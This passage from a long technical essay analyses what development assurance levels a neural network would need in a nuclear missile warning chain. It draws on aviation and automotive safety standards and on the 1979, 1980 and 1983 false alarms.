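- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

In TR 5469, the evidence needed also depends on what the AI does. A network that makes decisions within a safety function needs much more evidence than one that conventional logic keeps from affecting safety. A network that requests braking behind an ASIL D guard could come close to the less demanding case, at least for unwanted braking. The guard does not help with missed obstacles, so the network would remain part of the safety function there. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440 to provide them.

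Carmakers seldom publish the ASILs of their networks, so it is hard to establish which arrangement they usually choose. Suppliers advertise ASIL ratings for the chips and operating systems that run these networks. A chip's ASIL B or D rating does not show that a network running on it will recognise a pedestrian, though the chip may be very good at detecting its own faults.

### Process or measured performance?

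The FAA has doubts about the draft aviation standard because it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. In meetings with industry, the agency listed six characteristics that it expects manufacturers to turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones;
- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
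- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much a small change in the input alters the output;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Two teams could follow the same process equally well and produce networks that miss 1% and 5% of vehicles. If the system's requirements allowed a 5% miss rate, both networks could reach level C. If the conventional channel paired with each network caught the same share of its misses, the second system would still miss five times as many vehicles as the first, at the same assurance levels.

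A perception network will always make some errors, and its developers know this when they approve it. The SAE and EUROCAE committee accepts this and describes machine learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. It therefore differs from the FAA mainly in emphasis.

A measured error rate is also only as reliable as the process used to prepare the test data. Suppose the network misses 100 vehicles in 10,000 test images. If the images are independent and representative, its true miss rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But if the test set includes near-copies of the training images or has no trailers, that bound could be badly wrong even though the calculation is correct. Only checks on how the team collected the data and separated the training and test sets would reveal this.

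The FAA's approach gives a safety assessor more useful information about a pair of channels, if the process shows that the measurements are trustworthy. It also makes the limits of the evidence clearer. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than 1 vehicle in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss, and they would have to repeat the test after any retraining.

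## How do nuclear warning chains use independence, and when has it failed?

Nuclear warning chains look for missiles with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that each can expose the other's mistakes. The equipment that processes and distributes the sensors' data is much less independent. Two of the three best-documented false alarms began in such equipment at a single US command centre, and the third began with a single Soviet satellite. Each time, people found evidence unaffected by the fault, but they took between a few minutes and half an hour to conclude that the alarm was false.

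### How the chain works

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe the US chain for the Senate. The United States has since replaced much of the equipment, but the chain had these stages:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch.
2. Ground radars detect the missile itself. The Pave Paws radars pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the BMEWS radars pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later.
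3. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, combine and analyse the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.
4. Communications equipment sends NORAD's results to three other command posts. These are the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and an alternate centre in Maryland.
5. Officers at the four posts discuss the warning in a conference call.

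There were three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at any unusual signal. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Display conferences, the lowest level, were routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,703 of them for events that posed no threat, or about seven a day, and another 147, about two a week, for possible threats to North America. Only four threats reached the second level.

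An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile can take much less. The time left for a decision is even shorter. President Carter's national security adviser believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

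The chain also keeps some people independent of each other. NORAD judges whether an attack is under way, but it does not command the forces that would retaliate. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping these jobs separate, although they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology means seeking confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physics, here the heat of a missile's engine and the reflection of radar waves. Its main advantage is that different things cause false alarms in each sensor. In 1960, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite designed to detect rocket engines would not have raised that alarm. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in a satellite, but it does not look like a missile on radar.

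Two independent sensors can still be wrong together by chance. Suppose that the satellites and the radars each give 50 false indications a year at random times, and that each indication takes five minutes to clear up. Two such indications overlap if they begin within five minutes of each other, which is a window of ten minutes. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected number of overlaps is:

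50 × 50 × 10 / 525,600 ≈ 0.05 a year

This is about one in 21 years. The two would also have to show similar missiles coming from similar places, so a convincing coincidence would be much rarer. But a fault in equipment that handles both sets of data could produce matching false warnings without any coincidence.

The second sensor may also be late or missing. For the first few minutes of an attack, only satellites can detect it. Russia's coverage has also had gaps. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) concludes from the state of Russia's satellites that, during an alarm in 1995, its leaders could rule out an attack by US land-based missiles but could not reliably rule out one from submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia's ground radar network was also incomplete.

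Sometimes the confirmation has to come from a second sensor of the same type. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US west coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the conference call, described the incident in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Procedure called for the duty officer to bring in the defence secretary and other leaders, but the officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The independent radar helped only because the officer departed from the procedure.

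Agreement between satellites and radars also cannot show whether a missile launch is an attack. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands during a submarine exercise, and the early path of one seemed consistent with an impact in the United States.

### What the sensors share downstream

The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to NORAD and the three other command posts. Those three posts also received NORAD's analysis, so their officers could compare two displays of a submarine-launched attack. Every other sensor, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD. If NORAD's equipment altered a BMEWS report, the other posts had no separate copy to check it against.

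*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, calls the communications segment the most critical element of NORAD's computer system because it controlled all communications. The segment had two computers, one handling live data and the other on standby. The whole system contained 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Cheyenne Mountain also lacked an uninterruptible power supply for the critical computers, so they were exposed to the same power problems.

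The three alarms below involved different shared parts.

| Alarm | Shared part | Independent evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's warning computers | Satellites and radars, seen directly | First doubts within a minute; judged false in six to eight minutes |
| June 1980 | Equipment that wrote NORAD's outgoing messages | Direct sensor data and NORAD's own screens | First denial within three minutes; conference ended after 32 |
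| September 1983 | One satellite's view of the US missile fields | Ground radars, after a delay | About 23 minutes until the duty officer was sure |

### November 1979: a test shown as an attack

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several centres saw the same attack, but their agreement was no evidence that it was real, because they had all received the warning from NORAD.

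Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. By Brown's account, the officers conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment.

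Even so, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard in one telephone call that 250 missiles were coming, and in a second that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. This account comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a colleague to whom Brzezinski told the story.

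Brown concluded that the redundant warning paths had provided the basis for the right decisions. He also told Carter that a new rule had ruled out a repeat, because nobody could now connect the test computer without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned in advance. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more in the next four months. On 5 March, the computer at a new Pave Paws site treated a simulated missile as a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position.

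Neither mistake caused any military reaction, and a NORAD general officer monitored both tests. For the second, organisers had also told everyone involved 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open. But these errors were in one respect worse than November's, because they entered at the sensors' end of the chain. Officers could check the November false attack against the sensors. A simulated attack that entered through a sensor site would reach them as sensor data, and only another sensor or knowledge of the test could show that it was false.

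NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate building at a cost of $16 million. It never managed to reproduce the exact failure.

### June 1980: a faulty chip in the message equipment

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so different posts received different numbers.

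*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the timing from the declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

| Minutes from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
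| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
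| 32 | The conference ends |

Independent evidence was available from the start. SAC could see that the satellites and the Pave Paws radars had detected nothing. NORAD's own screens also showed no attack, because their data bypassed the faulty equipment, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. The drawback of this separation was that NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the numbers that were alarming everyone else.

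It is therefore hard to explain why the conference lasted so long. Hart and Goldwater accept that the Pentagon raised its level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD had rejected the warning nine minutes earlier. He thinks the officers followed their checklists instead of acting on what they knew.

The officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts were receiving very different figures. The last two reasons depended on the fault being random. A design error in the software that analysed the data could have shown every post the same plausible attack, as the test scenario did in November. The officers would then have had only the sensor readings as evidence against it.

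The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same configuration to find its cause. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it failed. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines and took 17 minutes to stand them down, even though the display conference had formally ended after four minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The backup provided real design diversity but lacked some of the displays NORAD used for detailed assessment.

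The official explanation is not quite complete. Four groups of specialists examined the suspect chip and ruled out tarnish as the cause, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests. Podvig also points out that inserting twos does not account for the 9,000 missiles that one display showed for a few seconds on 28 May, or the 6 that another showed on 6 June.

GAO put more of the blame on the software, which did not check outgoing warnings properly. NORAD added programs to compare each outgoing message with the original data, installed a display of everything it sent, and changed the line check to an ordinary test message. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any sign of attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, describes a new rule under which SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor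 data arrived.

The new rule made a false alert less likely, but it gave the crews less time to escape a real attack. Brown also worried about missed warnings, and told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to lead people to ignore a real one. In 1985, after the repairs, GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring and that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts did not process data identically.

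### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet Union's ground radars could give its leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning. In 1983 it added satellites to extend this to about 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite system reported a launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings.

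Forden and colleagues think that the satellite, Cosmos 1382, detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Its designers had given it a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural background light, which normally prevented false alarms. Near the autumn equinox, however, that angle helped to cause this false alarm, because the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

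All five reports came from one satellite at one angle to the Sun, so they were not five independent pieces of evidence. Petrov recalled in an interview, quoted in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that a detection also had to pass 28 or 29 computer checks. These presumably all used the same satellite's data, so they could not make up for the lack of a second sensor.

Other operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but the protocol required him to rely on the computer. The ground radars showed no attack either, according to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs. At first this was only weak evidence against an attack, because real missiles would have needed about 15 minutes to rise into the radars' view. Dual phenomenology therefore could not help during the extra minutes of warning that the satellites had been built to provide.

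Petrov reported a malfunction, partly because he believed that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That was an assumption about American strategy, and it would have been wrong in a small attack. By his own account, he was sure only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning before anyone acted on it, so the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a war is probably too strong.

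To fix the problem, the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite over the eastern Atlantic from the following year, so that it could always see the US missile fields from two very different angles. Both satellites still relied on infrared light, but reflections could not dazzle both at once. Here engineers knew exactly which input the first channel handled badly and chose a second channel that would handle it well.

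### Sagan's objection to redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, takes a much more pessimistic view of these incidents than Brown did. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treats them as the kind of accident that complex organisations should expect. He argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape when the false warnings were symptoms of more serious problems in the design of the command system, and that they then persuaded themselves the system was foolproof. He adds that luck helped, since officers might have launched the bombers if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with one of the alarms.

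In later work, Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. The added parts can introduce new common causes of failure. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks, for example by running a system faster or closer to its limits.

The line-check message of 1980 is a good example of the first. NORAD sent it to make communication more reliable, but it let a single chip report an attack to several command posts. The two false readings in March 1980 are also examples, because both came from tests meant to prove that parts of the system worked. The evidence for the third is more debatable. According to the National Security Archive, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argues that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack weakened in the late 1970s, when the United States built the option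 of launching under attack into its war plans. But better warning may have been only one of several reasons for that change.

The reply to Sagan is that independent confirmation worked. Hart and Goldwater conclude that people correctly evaluated the false information in June 1980 and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible, and an attack would have required many more steps.

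The reply is correct about what happened, but the record is too short to show that confirmation is reliable. The four US threat assessment conferences, the alarm of 6 June and Petrov's alarm make six serious cases, all resolved safely. If each were a fair and independent test, six successes would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure in a serious case is below 39%. Including all 147 possible threats in the US figures would lower this bound to about 2%, but most of those were much easier to judge.

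In every one of these cases, the error affected only part of the chain, and somebody could look at a part it had not reached. That may not be true of a future alarm. Sagan's argument is strongest for an error that enters before the paths divide or after they rejoin, and having more sensors or command posts does not protect against such an error.

### Safety rules for military software

US military standards do allow less rigour on the basis of a system's architecture. MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's general standard for system safety, bases the level of rigour for software on the severity of the possible accident and the amount of control the software has. The rules for a catastrophic accident are as follows.

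| Role of the software | Work required, besides safety testing |
|---|---|
| It acts alone, or leaves limited time for something else to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code |
| It has redundant, independent protection against each hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design |
| It only informs decisions, and nobody has to act on it to avoid the accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture |

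The second row includes software that produces safety-critical information for important decisions, which fairly describes missile warning. Independent protection therefore removes the code analysis, a smaller concession than ISO 26262's QM channel. In 1980, the software behind SAC's display of submarine-launched missiles might have qualified for this reduction, because SAC also had direct data. The reduction would have been harder to justify for the BMEWS figures, which reached SAC only through NORAD.

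The standard covers defence systems in general, so a contract for a warning system can require it. But it deals with accidents that cause unintended death, injury or damage. The developers would have to decide that a false or missed warning counts as a hazard, even though people must act on the warning before anyone is harmed.

The rules specific to nuclear weapons have a narrower purpose. The Defense Department's four nuclear surety standards aim to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without authority, and inadvertent arming or launch, and to keep the weapons secure. The Air Force manual AFMAN 91-119 applies these aims to the software of nuclear weapon systems. The standards leave the most dangerous result of a warning error, a launch ordered by a president because of a false warning, to other rules. Such an order would be valid, so the launch would not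 violate any of the four.

### Policy on AI in warning

Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons have mostly concerned the final decision to use them. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said AI should not decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. The following month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

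A military could keep all three of these commitments and still use a neural network to classify satellite signals or combine them with radar tracks, which could change what every person in the conference sees. Podvig makes the same point about the phrase "human in the loop", since people already make these decisions with information that computers have processed.

He asks what would have happened in June 1980 if SAC's screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a few odd numbers. SAC's officers could phone NORAD, which could check the sensors and report that they had detected nothing. If NORAD's staff had not known how the AI system reached its assessment, the call might not have settled whether the warning was real.

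## What levels would a neural network need in a nuclear warning chain?

A neural network that shares a warning decision with one conventional detector would need level A if both a false warning and a missed warning count as catastrophic. The two channels will sometimes disagree, and any rule for settling the disagreement would let an error in the network cause one of those failures by itself. The network could have level C if two level A detectors voted alongside it. Aviation regulators do not currently consider networks above level C, so the three-channel design is more realistic.

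These levels come from applying ARP4754A's table to a kind of system it was not written for. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published a similar allocation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, reports that AI integration into nuclear systems is under way but that the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it are not. MIL-STD-882E is probably the closest official rule. It reduces the work required on software that has independent protection, but it has no table of paired levels.

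Suppose a satellite watches for the heat of missile engines. A hand-written program (the detector) and a neural network each decide whether its images show an attack. A voter combines the two answers and either sends a warning to the command centre or sends nothing.

When the FAA classifies a failure condition, it counts indirect consequences and harm to people outside the aircraft. A false warning could lead a president to order a launch, and a missed warning could leave leaders too little time to respond and bomber crews too little time to escape. Officers would review any warning before a launch, but we assume for now that assessors class both failures as catastrophic.

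### Two channels and one vote

If both channels must agree before the voter sends a warning, a false warning takes two errors, so the channels form one functional failure set and can share the levels. But either channel can cause a missed warning alone, by failing to report a real attack the other has detected. If one channel is enough to trigger a warning, a missed warning takes two errors, but either channel can cause a false warning alone.

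| Voting rule | False warning | Missed warning | Level each channel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | Takes two errors: A and at least C, or B and B | Takes one error: A for each | A |
| One is enough | Takes one error: A for each | Takes two errors: A and at least C, or B and B | A |

If the voter follows the channels whenever they agree, only two other rules are possible. It could follow the network in every disagreement, but the network would then decide every outcome and need level A. Or it could follow the detector in every disagreement, in which case the network would never affect a warning. Any two-channel vote in which the network can affect the warning therefore requires the network to meet level A.

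Replacing the yes-or-no answers with confidence scores does not help. If a change in the network's score can change the result while the detector is working correctly, the network can cause a failure by itself.

Random hardware faults are a separate problem, because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. In a two-channel vote, a hardware fault in one channel could cause a false or missed warning even if both programs were at level A. Engineers could address this by duplicating the hardware inside each channel.

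The voter needs level A too, because an error in it could cause either failure. With two yes-or-no inputs, it has only four cases, so engineers could test it completely and classify it as simple. In practice, it would also have to determine whether two reports a few seconds apart refer to the same launch, which is harder to test.

### Adding a third channel

Suppose the designers add a second conventional detector with a different design and use two-out-of-three voting, in which the voter follows the majority. It then takes errors in two channels to cause a false warning or a missed one. Each pair of channels forms a functional failure set and has to satisfy the table.

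| Network | First detector | Second detector | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | A | Yes |
| B | B | B | Yes |
| C | A | B | No, because the network and the second detector would be at C and B |
| C | B | B | No, for the same reason with either detector |

The network can therefore have level C only if both detectors have level A. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, by Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, describes the same effect in overlapping failure sets. In their example, if one item has level C, the item paired with it must be raised to level A.

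Sorokos and colleagues also give each level an illustrative development cost: 50 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. By these figures, a network at C with two detectors at A costs 120, the same as three channels at B. The tie matters little in practice at present, because a network cannot yet have level B.

Voting reduces both missed attacks and false alarms only if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel gives the wrong answer on 1 event in 1,000, whether the event is a real attack or something harmless such as sunlight on a cloud.

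| Voting rule | Harmless events that cause a false warning | Attacks that the system misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |
| One of two is enough | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Two out of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

Now suppose the errors come from hard events, as they did with the flooded runways. One event in 100 is hard, and each channel gets a hard event wrong with probability 0.1. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong on a hard event is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The vote then fails on 0.00028 of events, or about 1 in 3,600, which is less than four times better than a single channel.

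With both detectors at level A, the network's answer matters only when the detectors disagree. This is useful because two detectors have no good way to settle a disagreement themselves. But a third conventional detector at level C could also do this, so the network is worth including only if it makes different mistakes from the two level A detectors. The designers would need to measure that on events where the detectors disagreed, since the network decides only those. Such events may be too rare to measure it well.

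### Classing a missed warning as less severe

A government might reject the assumption that a missed warning is catastrophic. If its submarines at sea would survive an attack, it could still retaliate even if the warning never came. Most of the deaths from the attack would happen with or without a warning, so the assessors might count only the harm that a warning could have prevented.

This affects the vote in which both channels must agree. A false warning remains catastrophic in the table below.

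| Class of a missed warning | Lowest level for the network | Level its detector then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A |
| Hazardous | B | B |
| Major or less | C | A |

The network can have level C only if a missed warning is no worse than major, which in aviation means a significant loss of safety margin and possibly some injuries. That condition is hard to meet, because without a warning, leaders might die before they could give an order, and bombers would still be on the ground. A country that relied on launching its land-based missiles before they were hit could hardly classify a missed warning as only major.

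By the same argument, a government that had firmly ruled out launching on warning might class a false warning as major. It could then let either channel trigger a warning, with the network at level C and the detector at level A. It would have to be very sure that its leaders would keep to the policy even when their screens showed an attack.

Either choice is a strategic judgement, because safety engineers cannot work out how many submarines would survive or what an adversary believes about them. The judgement can also go out of date. If an adversary learned to track the submarines, a missed warning would become more serious. The network would then need a higher assurance level than its developers had worked to, probably years after they had finished.

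### Sending disagreements to people

The voter could pass disagreements to officers instead of settling them itself. Warning centres already work in a similar way. Existing systems rely on human operators to interpret the data and assess the threat (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

The officers would have the casting vote, making them the third channel in a two-out-of-three system. By the same reasoning, a network at level C would need a detector at level A and officers whose judgement deserved as much confidence as a level A program. ARP4754A provides no way to judge whether they do, because it assigns levels to functions and items, not people. The FAA includes crew procedures among its techniques for fail-safe design, but says that one technique is seldom adequate by itself. Officers with a few minutes to judge an apparent nuclear attack might also be too overloaded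 to rely on. In aviation, such overload in a flight crew is classed as hazardous.

The officers count as a third channel only if they can reliably finish their review in time. President Carter's adviser expected the president to have three to seven minutes to decide, but in June 1980 NORAD took 29 minutes to report formally that there was no attack. The designers therefore have to choose what the system does if time runs out before the officers finish. If it sends no warning, a network that overlooks a real attack can cause a missed warning, even though the detector was right and the officers made no mistake. If it sends one, a network that wrongly reports an attack can cause a false warning.

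The officers also need to judge the data before they see the network's output. Suppose officers who work only from the sensor data accept 1 false report in 20, but accept half of those they know the network has classified as real. Showing them the output would make them ten times as likely to accept such a false report. The network and the officers would no longer be independent, so assessors should treat them as a single member that needs level A.

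Agahi gives an example from conventional war of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. In February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The military had used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster.

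A warning centre could give the raw data to a separate team and ask the team to record its judgement before anyone mentions the network. The team would know from being called that the channels disagreed, but not which one had reported an attack. The centre would need extra trained people on duty at all hours, and displays that the network has not filtered.

Disagreement between channels is much easier to handle on the driverless freight train. If it persists, the train makes an emergency stop, and an unnecessary stop causes little more than a delay. A warning chain has no comparable safe fallback, because sending a warning risks a false alarm and withholding one risks missing an attack.

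The nearest equivalent is a step that commanders can reverse, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft. One channel could be enough to trigger this step, while a report to the president would require both channels. However, an adversary might see the bombers preparing and think an attack was starting. The network would still need level A unless assessors accepted that a missing report mattered much less once the crews were ready.

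### The same vote under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 gives the same answer as aviation if both failures have the top rating. Take the vote in which both channels must agree, and write two safety goals at ASIL D:

- The system must not report an attack that is not happening.
- The system must report an attack that is happening.

A correct "no" from either channel is enough to meet the goal about false reports, so engineers can split that goal into two redundant requirements and use any permitted pair, including QM(D) for the network and D(D) for the detector. They cannot split the goal about real attacks this way, because neither channel can send a warning unless the other agrees. Both channels need ASIL D for that goal, so the network needs ASIL D overall.

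Two-out-of-three voting fits the standard less well, because decomposition strictly requires each channel to achieve the goal alone, and here no channel can do that for either goal. If assessors were willing to apply the addition rule used by Parker and colleagues to each pair of channels, the network could be rated QM if both detectors were ASIL D, or ASIL A if both were ASIL C.

The outcome changes if engineers rate the hazards as they would for a car. The system is always exposed to false warnings, so that hazard might rate S3, E4 and C3, or ASIL D. A missed warning can happen only during an attack, which is very rare, so it might rate S3, E1 and C3, for a total of 7, or ASIL A. The network could then have ASIL A beside a detector at ASIL C, even with only two channels.

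This result is a reason for caution about applying the method to nuclear warning. The exposure ratings describe driving situations such as icy roads, which do not depend on anyone's intentions. The severity ratings stop at injuries that are probably fatal, so they do not distinguish a crash that kills the driver from an attack that kills millions.

### Three places to put the network

So far, the network and the detector have examined images from one satellite. Designers could also put the network at later points in the chain, and US projects and proposals come close to each option.

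The network could filter out false detections **inside one sensor's processing**. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that separates probable missiles from other objects by how fast and how high they fly and what shape they have.

A neural network could serve as a separate cross-check on a warning that conventional equipment had already produced. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

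The network could also **fuse** satellite and radar data into one assessment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, says the aim is to reduce confusion in missile defence.

The table assumes that both failures are catastrophic. In the top row, the satellite chain reports a launch only if its detector and the network agree, and the command centre issues a warning if either that chain or the radar chain reports a launch.

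| Placement | What can cause a false warning | What can cause a missed warning | Lowest level for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the satellite chain | Radar chain alone; detector and network together | Radar chain and detector together; radar chain and network together | C, with the radar chain and the detector at A |
| Cross-check that can block a warning | Conventional chain and network together | Conventional chain alone; network alone | A |
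| Fusion of both sensors | Network alone | Network alone | A |

Filtering inside one chain is the most favourable arrangement because the radars can still report an attack that the network has wrongly deleted. But during the first few minutes of an attack, when only the satellites can detect it, the network could by itself cause a missed warning. If losing those minutes would be catastrophic, the network needs level A. The satellite's sensor and any shared preprocessing also need level A, because sunlight that looked like a launch could cause errors in both the detector and the network.

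ARP4754A's limit on repeated splits prevents engineers from lowering the network's level further by taking credit for both the satellite-radar pair and the detector-network pair. Suppose both sensor chains must agree before a warning goes out, and the engineers give each chain level B to protect against false warnings. They cannot split the satellite chain into a detector and a network at level C each, because the full set would be B, C and C. If the network has level C, the detector has to stay at B.

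Fusing the data loses most of the benefit of having two kinds of sensor. The satellites and radars may be independent, but every report passes through the network, which forms a functional failure set by itself. A conventional fusion program in the same place would also need level A. NORAD's message equipment was in a similar position in 1980, and officers recognised the false warning because they had sensor data that did not pass through it. A fused display would be easier to justify if officers kept separate displays of the sensor data and had time to use them, although this again relies on people as a channel.

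### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

The aviation scale stops at the loss of an aircraft. Suppose an airliner carries 200 people and a nuclear war would kill 100 million. At the same failure rate, the war would cause 500,000 times as many expected deaths per hour. To equalize expected deaths, the usual target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would have to fall to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the warning chain. A warning chain does run for far fewer hours than a fleet of airliners, and at 10⁻⁹ per hour one chain would fail about once in 114,000 years. But this target applies to random faults. For development errors, nobody has defined a level above A, so level A is the most the method can require, and it may not be enough.

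ARP4754A's allowance for rare outside threats, such as windshear, is also hard to apply to nuclear warning. Beland's slides plot levels A to C against the probability of the external event, on a scale from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. A missile warning system also protects against an outside threat. If assessors put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour, they might conclude that a missed warning justified less than level A.

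A missile attack may not count as an external event under the existing definitions. The FAA's definition excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", which seems to cover such an attack. The definition in ARP4754B, which EASA quotes, excludes only sabotage. The reason for the exclusion applies equally to a missile attack, even if an attack on a country is not sabotage of its warning system. An adversary who knew that the system would miss an attack might be more willing to launch one, whereas a poor detector on an aircraft does not make windshear more likely. Engineers therefore cannot estimate the chances of an attack and of a miss separately and multiply them.

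Because attacks are rare, false warnings also matter more. If an attack came once in 1,000 years and a false warning once in 100 years, only 1 warning in 11 would be real.

Deliberate deception is the hardest part to deal with. The evidence that two channels fail independently comes from events that occur by chance. In the notation used earlier, the channels fail together with probability E[q_A q_B], an average over all inputs. An adversary can look for the input on which q_A q_B is highest. An input that defeats both channels might arise naturally once in a million events, but an adversary who had found it could produce it on the day of an attack.

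Using different sensors in the two channels makes an attack harder, because the adversary has to mislead both sensors in a consistent way. Using different software with the same sensor probably helps less. Fenn and colleagues include adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a network fail, among the surprises that make a monitor difficult to specify. The network's own confidence score is a poor safeguard, because it may be high even when the network's answer to such an input is wrong.

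Aviation handles deliberate interference through separate security standards, such as RTCA's DO-326, which the FAA lists alongside its safety guidance. A warning chain would need a similar security analysis in addition to its assurance levels. A higher level might remove some errors that an adversary could exploit, but the table includes no credit for resisting an adversary and no way to measure that resistance.

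### A network that can neither raise nor block a warning

A network could instead assist the people who check warnings, with no connection to the voter. It might flag an infrared signature that did not resemble any known missile, or a sensor that was behaving strangely. Agahi considers fault detection especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. A simple conventional check would be enough for some faults, such as the June 1980 chip failure.

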